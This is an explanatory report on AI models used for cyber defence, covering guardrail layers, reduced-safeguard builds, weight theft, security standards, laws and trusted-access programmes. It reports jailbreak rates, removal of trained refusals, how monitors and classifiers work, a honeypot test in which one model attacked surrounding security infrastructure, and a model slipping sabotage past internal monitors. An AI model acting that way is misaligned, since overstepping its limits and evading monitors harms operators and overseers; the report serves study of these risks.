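# AI models for cyber defence and the handling of versions without guardrails

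## What guardrails are and what it means to remove them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. The most capable can also find security flaws in code and work out how to attack them. The companies that build the leading models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer this ability to people who defend software, so that defenders can repair flaws before criminals or hostile states use them. The companies also try to keep it from attackers by using guardrails, or safeguards. These are all the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, including trained refusals, separate systems that screen requests, identity checks, monitoring and account bans.

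Safeguards also obstruct legitimate work, because an engineer who wants a working attack on her own company's server sends much the same request as a criminal who wants to break into it. Developers therefore run some versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards switched off. A reduced-safeguard build is any version or configuration with fewer safeguards than the public one, and a no-guardrail build has none. By 2026 developers were offering such builds to selected customers as well as using them internally.

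### Why a model for defenders is dual use

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a method that uses the mistake to take control of the system, and a patch fixes the mistake. A defender has to find the vulnerability, prove that it matters and fix it.

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how much these tasks overlap. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how an Anthropic model found it. When a computer confirms that it has received data from another, it names ranges of bytes. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible but did not check the start. A start value about 2^31 away from the true position overflowed the arithmetic, so the code treated it as both too low and too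 high. The code then wrote to an invalid memory address and the machine crashed. Anyone who understands the flaw in this detail knows both what to send to crash the machine and which check is missing.

The search was simple. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and asked the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test possible flaws, and wrote a report with a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. The exploit saves software maintainers from chasing false alarms, but it is also a starting point for an attack. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this work. The ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

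These abilities do not improve at the same rate, though. For a while, a model could be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ability that most concerned Anthropic's testers was combining partial footholds into a complete chain of attack.

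A model's skill at repair can differ from its skill at attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system identified 77% of the synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared attack and repair in five nonpublic software environments, where models could not rely on published fixes. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. After a defender had stopped the first exploit, another one still succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. The intervals were not independent, so this is not a general failure rate for patches, but it does explain why defenders want to test their repairs with attacks.

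Knowledge and tools are dual use when they serve both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guidance page for software developers, includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), vulnerability research and malware analysis among its examples of dual-use work. AI developers tend to restrict the creation of exploits rather than all such work. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report, in September 2026 alongside what was then its strongest public model. According to the card, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for verified defenders. Anthropic likewise lets its public model Claude Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks riskier dual-use work.

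### The layers of safeguards

**Trained refusals** are stored in the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and every copy of the weights includes the refusals. Users try to get around them with jailbreaks, prompts designed for that purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, so about one in twelve got past the refusals. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Attacker models had produced these prompts to defeat earlier models, which favours Astra in the comparison, although half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data.

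**Classifiers** are separate AI systems that read a model's incoming requests and its answers, and flag or block harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a public model from June 2026, describes two stages. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The verdicts of the probe and the second model together determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, a flagged request then falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 95% of sessions in early data involved no fallback.

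In a test on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The model can therefore do a fair amount of work on a long task before the safeguards flag it. OpenAI adds a safeguard for higher-risk uses. When a detector finds signs of a harmful answer in the model's internal activity, the system pauses the answer midway until another check clears or blocks it.

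**Identity and account checks** concern the user. Trusted access means giving verified users capabilities or permissions that the public does not get. Individuals can verify their identity with OpenAI, and organisations can apply for whole teams. OpenAI also requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to switch on stronger account security. If an account repeatedly tries to chain exploits together, OpenAI may watch it more closely, apply stricter refusals, or suspend it. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's interface can tag each of them with an identifier, so that one abusive user does not cause the others to lose access.

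**Logging and later review** catch attacks that no single message reveals. A user can split an attack into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products, and reviewers can connect the steps only if there is a record of them. Anthropic requires all traffic on its strongest models to be kept for 30 days, and logs each time a person looks at the data. Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps nothing, which conflicts with the need for review. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit such arrangements for its more permissive models.

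### Four builds that share a name

People use "a model without guardrails" for at least four things, and the differences decide how much trouble each can cause.

A *helpful-only model* is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. According to *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025), leading AI companies widely use such models as internal tools for testing. Companies normally give staff, but not customers, access to them. These models refuse few requests, if any. Classifiers would defeat the purpose of most tests, so the remaining safeguards are the company's logs and its control over who may run the model.

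A *cyber-permissive variant* is a model that has had further training to accept security work that the standard model refuses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, from April 2026, is an example. OpenAI says it is less likely to refuse legitimate security work and has added skills, such as analysing compiled software without its source code. Refusals outside security work remain in place. OpenAI provides the variant to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, after identity checks and with conditions on record-keeping.

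Using the *public model's weights with classifiers off* requires no retraining. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic serves Fable 5 to everyone behind the new classifiers and Mythos 5 to approved partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Any refusals trained into the weights remain, as do identity checks and the 30-day record. Safeguards can also be lifted for some subjects and not others. Anthropic planned a version for biomedical researchers without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on.

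A *copy of the weights outside the developer's control* keeps only the trained refusals, and the holder can train those away. Zhao and Dong did this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. They produced Jinx, a variant that answers every query without refusing. For a closed model such as Astra or Mythos 5, only the developer and the companies that host it should have a copy of the weights.

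| Kind of build | Layers left | Can the developer revoke access? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Internal access control and logs | Yes |
| Cyber-permissive variant | Narrower refusals, identity checks, monitoring and logs; classifiers vary | Yes |
| Public weights, classifiers off | Trained refusals, identity checks, logs; often classifiers for other subjects | Yes |
| Copy outside the developer's control | Trained refusals, until the holder removes them | No |

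### Why developers make them

A developer cannot learn what a model can do by testing it with its safeguards on. For example, Fable 5's classifiers fired so consistently on cyber tests that its scores were almost identical to those of Opus 4.8, the fallback model, and Anthropic did not report them separately. With safeguards off, the same weights captured an average of 10.75 of the 16 capability markers in ExploitBench, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. A risk assessment needs the score without safeguards, because someone who steals the weights or finds a complete jailbreak gets that level of capability.

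Testing safeguards also calls for a version without them. Zhao and Dong suggest comparing a guarded model's answers with those of a helpful-only model, because safety training has failed wherever the guarded model gives similar harmful answers. Developers also remove outer safeguards to test how well an inner one works. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra's refusals without the production classifiers because a strong classifier could hide a weak refusal.

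*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, argues that good defence depends on controlled offensive research. The best evidence on what access achieves for defenders comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early use of Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Firms in different countries also differ in other ways, so I trust the direction of this result more than its exact size.

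The benefit also depends on who else has the tool. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance between attackers and defenders as unsettled and partly dependent on choices about access.

### Two kinds of leak and three dangers

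In an access leak, unauthorised people use a model on the developer's servers. The developer can cut them off and may be able to tell from its logs what they did, but they keep any exploits they obtained. They may also have collected enough answers to train a model of their own, a technique called distillation, which Fable 5's classifiers are designed to detect. In a weight leak, a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control, and nobody can recall it.

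Which build is stolen matters less in a weight leak than in an access leak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a thief who copied the guarded public model would also have the restricted one. The classifiers, identity checks and logs are on Anthropic's side and would stay there. Stealing a helpful-only model would only save the thief the work of removing the refusals. In an access leak, the build determines what the intruder can do immediately.

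Leaks are one source of harm among several. An outsider may get in, for instance by taking over a verified customer's account. On an ordinary public model the intruder would still face refusals and classifiers, but on a reduced-safeguard build the login may be the main barrier. An authorised person may also misuse the build. Identity checks do little against someone who has already passed them, so the developer has to rely on narrow permissions and its records. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes both compromised accounts and use outside an approved scope.

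Finally, the *build itself may act harmfully*, even without a malicious user. OpenAI tested for this with a honeypot, a deliberately tempting target. It gave models very hard exploit-writing tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of tests. Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that it would be reliable in other settings.

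Identity checks do not prevent a model from taking harmful actions on its own. Isolation can limit what the model reaches, and monitoring can stop it. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reviews the model's written reasoning and actions while it works and can pause a task, but a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. When OpenAI's staff instructed Astra to evade oversight in adversarial tests, the model sometimes got certain acts of sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

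## Up to 2025: guarding model weights and hacking tools against theft

Until AI developers began selling models for cyber work in 2026, their security plans dealt mainly with the theft of weights. Customers sent requests to the developer's servers and never held a copy of the model. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gave outsiders access through an online interface to keep control of its weights and source code. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, covers weight theft in detail but excludes misuse through legitimate interfaces. RAND researcher Sella Nevo told VentureBeat that he worried less about the models of the day than about what might arrive within two years.

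Governments and their contractors had by then spent decades trying to keep secret hacking tools from escaping, with mixed results.

### Exploits that escaped

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications. The most damaging, EternalBlue, appeared in April 2017. It exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network, and let an attacker take control of a machine without any action by its user. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

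Other attackers soon built EternalBlue, which the NSA had kept for its own operations, into programs that spread by themselves. In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. In June, NotPetya destroyed data and cost its victims an estimated $10 billion or more. Western governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

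Peter Williams worked at Trenchant, a specialised cybersecurity unit of the US defence company L3Harris, the news site CyberScoop reported. From about 2022 to 2025, he used his own access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The company sold such components only to the US government and selected allies, but Williams sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government. He signed written contracts for a payment for the components and further payments for later support.

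In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he must also forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million. The US attorney said he made up to $4 million. At the time of the plea she also said that foreign attackers had probably used the exploits against numerous victims, though neither announcement identifies any.

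### What carries over to a model

As with a stolen exploit, the owner of a stolen model cannot get it back. The owner may not notice the theft, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Williams kept stealing for three years. The people who need the material for their work are also well placed to take it.

An exploit, however, loses targets as people install patches. EternalBlue, for example, worked only on computers without Microsoft's patch. But a model can look for new flaws after maintainers fix the ones it has found, such as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. A stolen model would therefore stay useful to an attacker until defenders had much better tools or much better software.

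Their size makes model weights harder to steal than hacking tools. An exploit can fit in an email attachment, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a copy is slower to move and easier to spot. A thief also needs computers to run the model, but that costs little. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense.

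A customer can also use a model without receiving a copy of it, whereas the seller of an exploit normally has to hand it over. Online access looked like the safe choice because the developer can monitor what customers do and cut them off. But when a model writes an exploit for a customer, the exploit leaves the developer's servers as ordinary text. It is as small and portable as anything Williams sold, and securing the weights cannot stop it from spreading.

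### The LLaMA leak

Meta, the owner of Facebook, lost control of a model's weights in 2023 without a break-in. In February it began giving the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on a public message board, and copies spread too widely to recall. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta and the French company Mistral. Mistral, like Meta, had given weights to outsiders it trusted, and an employee of an early customer leaked them.

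A few months after the LLaMA leak, Meta published the weights of the next version openly, which makes the leak's harm hard to separate from the effects of that release. The leak is better evidence of how weights get out than of what a thief could do with a dangerous model.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, sorted into nine groups. Most are familiar from other kinds of theft. An attacker can exploit flaws in the company's software, steal or guess a password, defeat the system that checks passwords, or find a badly protected spare copy. They can also walk into the building, tamper with a supplier's product, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. More exotic attacks pick up signals that leak from hardware, or reach networks with no internet connection.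 A few, such as distillation, are particular to AI.

A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The thieves who broke into LastPass, a password manager, started by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Strong protection against one route of attack does little to block the others, so RAND advised companies to defend against all of them before perfecting their defences against any one.

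The experts then rated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each route against an average technology company. Eight routes were probably out of reach for criminals and ordinary insiders but within reach of states. RAND set five security levels, one for each class of attacker, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
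|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, encryption of weights during use |
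| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers of security |

SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 does, so it emphasises reducing the number of people who can access the weights directly and giving the rest an interface that lets them use the model but not copy it. SL5 was not achievable in 2024. RAND thought it would need new hardware and help from national security agencies, and saw no way for products then on sale to protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. A commercial model has to be online to serve its customers, so the strongest protection conflicts with selling access.

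The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed mainly about the bottom of the scale. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. The experts also differed widely on which measures protected weights best. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The levels are useful for checking whether a company has left an obvious gap, but they do not predict how often thieves would succeed.

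RAND has since applied the same method to the know-how behind AI systems. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 attack routes and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some insights away. Such insights are like exploits in that a thief needs to take far less information than a terabyte of weights.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In May 2025 Anthropic put many of these ideas into practice by applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The protections were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. This was a precaution against weapons development rather than cyberattacks, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

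Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. One of them, which the company considered unusual and experimental, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. Because the weights are large, the limit makes them slow to steal, which gives the security team more time to notice and block the transfer. As an illustration, two terabytes would take about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, but 18 days at 10 megabits per second.

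Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time. It also found that setting them forced staff to work out where data was flowing. But a cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and it would not have stopped Williams, whose files were presumably small.

Two-person approval deals with insiders more directly. An employee who wants access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval. Anthropic also allowed only approved software to run on staff computers, required extra review of changes to sensitive code, and planted decoys for intruders. About 5% of its employees worked on security.

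The standard covered criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and "basic insiders", as well as broad state campaigns that did not single out Anthropic. It excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state and targeted attacks by states. Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before activating the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under state control.

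Anthropic explained its reasoning in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat it was considering involved many people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than a theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore added little to the risk. By 2025, then, Anthropic no longer saw theft as the most likely way for a model to cause a biological disaster.

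That argument is weaker for a model that can write exploits. A single skilled buyer can do great damage with a good hacking tool, as the Shadow Brokers affair showed, and brokers already pay insiders to supply such buyers. Williams, a senior manager with authorised access and a Russian customer, looks much more like the insiders Anthropic excluded than those it covered.

ASL-3 also included an early rule that let Anthropic give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls provided equivalent assurance. Anthropic suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident plan. Organisations that passed the checks could get exemptions from particular classifiers, but Anthropic kept the right to switch the classifiers back on if it saw misuse. At the time, the rule mainly concerned biology because the new classifiers covered only biological weapons.

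#### What has replaced it

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has applied since 8 July. The policy no longer defines future safety levels by fixed lists of controls, which the company had found too rigid. A developer should instead make a strong argument that its protections are good enough against specified attackers. Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for its existing protections, which it promises to maintain or improve for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

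The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Only the industry recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. For models that automate research, the recommendations also cover the insiders whom ASL-3 left out, including the chief executive, and mention internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

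Anthropic now publishes its security goals in a separate plan, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on comparable physical security. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the goals are not binding, although Anthropic has said that missing them would reflect poorly on it. The rules AI companies adopted for their own staff in late 2026 go further in some respects.

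### Differential access

Good security around a model's weights keeps the model from attackers but does not give defenders access to it. A policy proposal in June 2025 addressed this problem with "differential access", in which a developer decides who gets a model's cyber abilities, and when, so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The first argument for it was that secrecy has limits, because attackers can use open-weight models only slightly behind the best ones, steal a better model, or build their own. If a developer refuses everyone access, defenders may face a tool they have never been able to use.

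The proposal described three approaches, from open to strict:

- **Promote access** suits abilities with little risk. The developer publishes the model or encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with early access or financial help.
- **Manage access** suits riskier abilities. The developer checks who its customers are, gives each of them only certain abilities, and monitors use.
- **Deny by default** keeps the most dangerous abilities for a few defenders. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments can use them.

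The choice depends on what the model can do, how well a defender could protect it, and how many other people rely on that defender. If a model is good at finding complicated flaws, the developer might give it first to vetted researchers and to the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code, because fixing that code protects everyone who uses it. Under the strictest scheme in the proposal, the operator keeps the model to itself and carries out simulated attacks as a service, so customers learn about their own weaknesses without getting an account.

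Schools and hospitals suffer frequent ransomware attacks, but under strict access rules they would be among the last to get a powerful model, because many of them lack the staff to use or protect one. The proposal partly addressed this by favouring organisations whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms. That helps schools and hospitals only if the benefits reach them in time.

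Under managed access, a thief can also steal an approved customer's login to abilities that the public cannot use, which is usually easier than copying terabytes of weights. RAND's levels provided little guidance on this because they concerned the weights. The proposal called for identity checks, controls on individual abilities and close monitoring, and the trusted access programmes of early 2026 resemble its managed form.

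### Legal duties for unreleased models

Most of these measures were voluntary. A 2025 California law and the European Union's 2024 AI Act impose duties that also apply to unreleased models, which can include helpful-only models and other internal builds.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most demanding requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of risk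 from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they have given the office in writing. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets developers choose their level of security, and its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow for hacking. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion, but a similar attack in which people directed a model at each step would probably fall outside that part of the definition.

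The duty to report incidents has a comparable gap. Theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 only if it leads to death or injury, so a company would not have to report a theft on that ground if no such harm followed. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, lists the unauthorised removal of weights as an incident in itself. That would suit cyber models better, because the damage from a stolen one may take months to appear and may be hard to trace.

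It is also difficult for outsiders to check whether companies are meeting these duties. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together the controls of a typical AI developer from company policies, safety reports and laws. They could not find who was responsible for the catastrophic risk assessments or the quarterly summaries that the law requires. They found someone with authority to expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody with authority to reduce it. They acknowledge that companies may well have appointed such people without saying so.

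Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the code's chapter on safety and security.

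The code is more specific than SB 53. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. They must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, and watch for copying to devices they do not manage. They must also check the backgrounds of people who could get access, and run models in closed environments so that a model cannot copy itself out. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they cover a model that never goes on sale. They do not cover a model less capable than one already available for anyone to download.

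Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

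## February to May 2026: looser models for verified defenders

Attackers and defenders often send a model the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason the company's earlier restrictions had hindered honest work. From February 2026, OpenAI therefore relied less on restricting what its models would do and more on checking who was asking, and users who proved their identity got help that others did not. Anthropic faced the same problem in April with Claude Mythos Preview and gave the model only to a few dozen organisations it had chosen.

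### GPT-5.3-Codex and the February pilot

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous abilities. A High model can automate either a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

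OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model had reached this level (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence of this but could not rule it out. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. However, the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular.

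OpenAI sorted security requests into three groups. The model helps fully with low-risk dual-use requests, which have a plausible educational or legitimate purpose. It answers high-risk dual-use requests, such as those for complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, but leaves out the most dangerous details. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or destroying data on someone else's system.

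A monitor then checked the model's traffic in two steps. A fast classifier picked out anything about cybersecurity and passed it to a second model, which assigned it to a group. On deliberately hard examples, the second model caught 77.8% of the risky requests and 88.8% of the risky answers. Only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI had chosen to accept false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

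These errors affected customers' access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone who logged in could use its full abilities at first, but if the monitor found signs of risky activity, OpenAI sent some of that traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. The request log recorded which model had responded. Customers could get the stronger model back by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, but OpenAI kept monitoring them and could remove those who repeatedly asked for help with harmful actions.

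The first version of this system checked accounts, so a security engineer flagged for one job could lose access to the stronger model for others. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, because it recognised that trusted access would not suit everyone. Until then, identity checks gave honest users a way past the monitor's mistakes. Researchers who wanted a still more permissive model could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme.

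### GPT-5.4-Cyber and the higher tiers

On 14 April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers with stricter verification. Customers in the lower tiers got existing models with fewer interruptions for work such as defensive programming and vulnerability research. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of the public model GPT-5.4. Some security partners had found that earlier models refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

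OpenAI had fine-tuned the variant to refuse less security work and to reverse engineer compiled software. Companies usually distribute programs in compiled form, as machine instructions without the readable source code. An analyst who finds a suspicious file on an infected computer has only those instructions to work from. So does an attacker looking for flaws in a commercial product, which makes reverse engineering useful for both defence and attack, like exploit writing, which the variant also refused less often.

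Two days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined the wider programme, including Bank of America, Cisco, Cloudflare and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security firms and researchers. It had also given the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. At the launch, OpenAI had told reporters that it was not yet offering the model to US government agencies for their own use.

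OpenAI warned that it might limit use of GPT-5.4-Cyber with zero data retention, meaning no stored records, or through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about who the user is, what system the model is working on and why. These arrangements matter more for a model that refuses less. If GPT-5.4-Cyber writes an exploit, OpenAI has to judge from the surrounding information whether the customer had permission to use it, and either arrangement can remove that information.

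OpenAI left both routes partly open. Its later terms for participants cover customers who use trusted access on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models. Trusted access does not include zero data retention by default, but customers can ask OpenAI about it.

### One published flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 May, describes three levels of access to the model. It illustrates the differences with a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let outsiders run commands on a server, and a patch was available.

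Suppose a company has installed the patch and wants to confirm that it works. An engineer asks the model to write and document a working exploit, then to run it against a live web address, using a harmless command that only reports the machine's operating system.

| Access | Intended work | Response in OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | General use and programming | Declined to write the exploit, or a safety system flagged the chat; the model could offer a version scanner and rules for searching logs |
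| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Most defensive work, such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches | Wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to attack a live address |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration testing and similar specialised work | Built a tool to attack the live address and tested it on the practice server |

The last request contained a web address but no evidence that the user owned it. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied, so the only assurance that the work was authorised came from OpenAI's approval of the account and the customer's promises. The command was harmless, but anyone who can run it on a server through this flaw can also run other commands.

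At the middle level, OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attempts to hide on a system and attacks on other people's computers. It recommended this level for most defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for defenders whose authorised work was still refused, and OpenAI offered it first to those protecting critical infrastructure.

The first preview's extra training mainly made it more permissive, so customers who moved up a level to use it mainly got a model that refused fewer requests. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to do better on every cyber test.

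From 1 June OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a login method that resists phishing. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing. OpenAI later renamed the programme Daybreak Access, with Blue and Red tiers, and now lists GPT-5.5-Cyber as a legacy model.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, a week before OpenAI's new tiers, and said it would not make the model generally available. Its abilities went well beyond the Firefox exploits and the OpenBSD flaw described earlier. Carlini and colleagues reported that it could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In one case it combined four flaws to break out of a browser and then through the operating system's protections. Anthropic engineers without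 formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and used a five-step scale to grade the worst crashes the models could cause. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. The earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step once and went no higher. Cheng and colleagues named this skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

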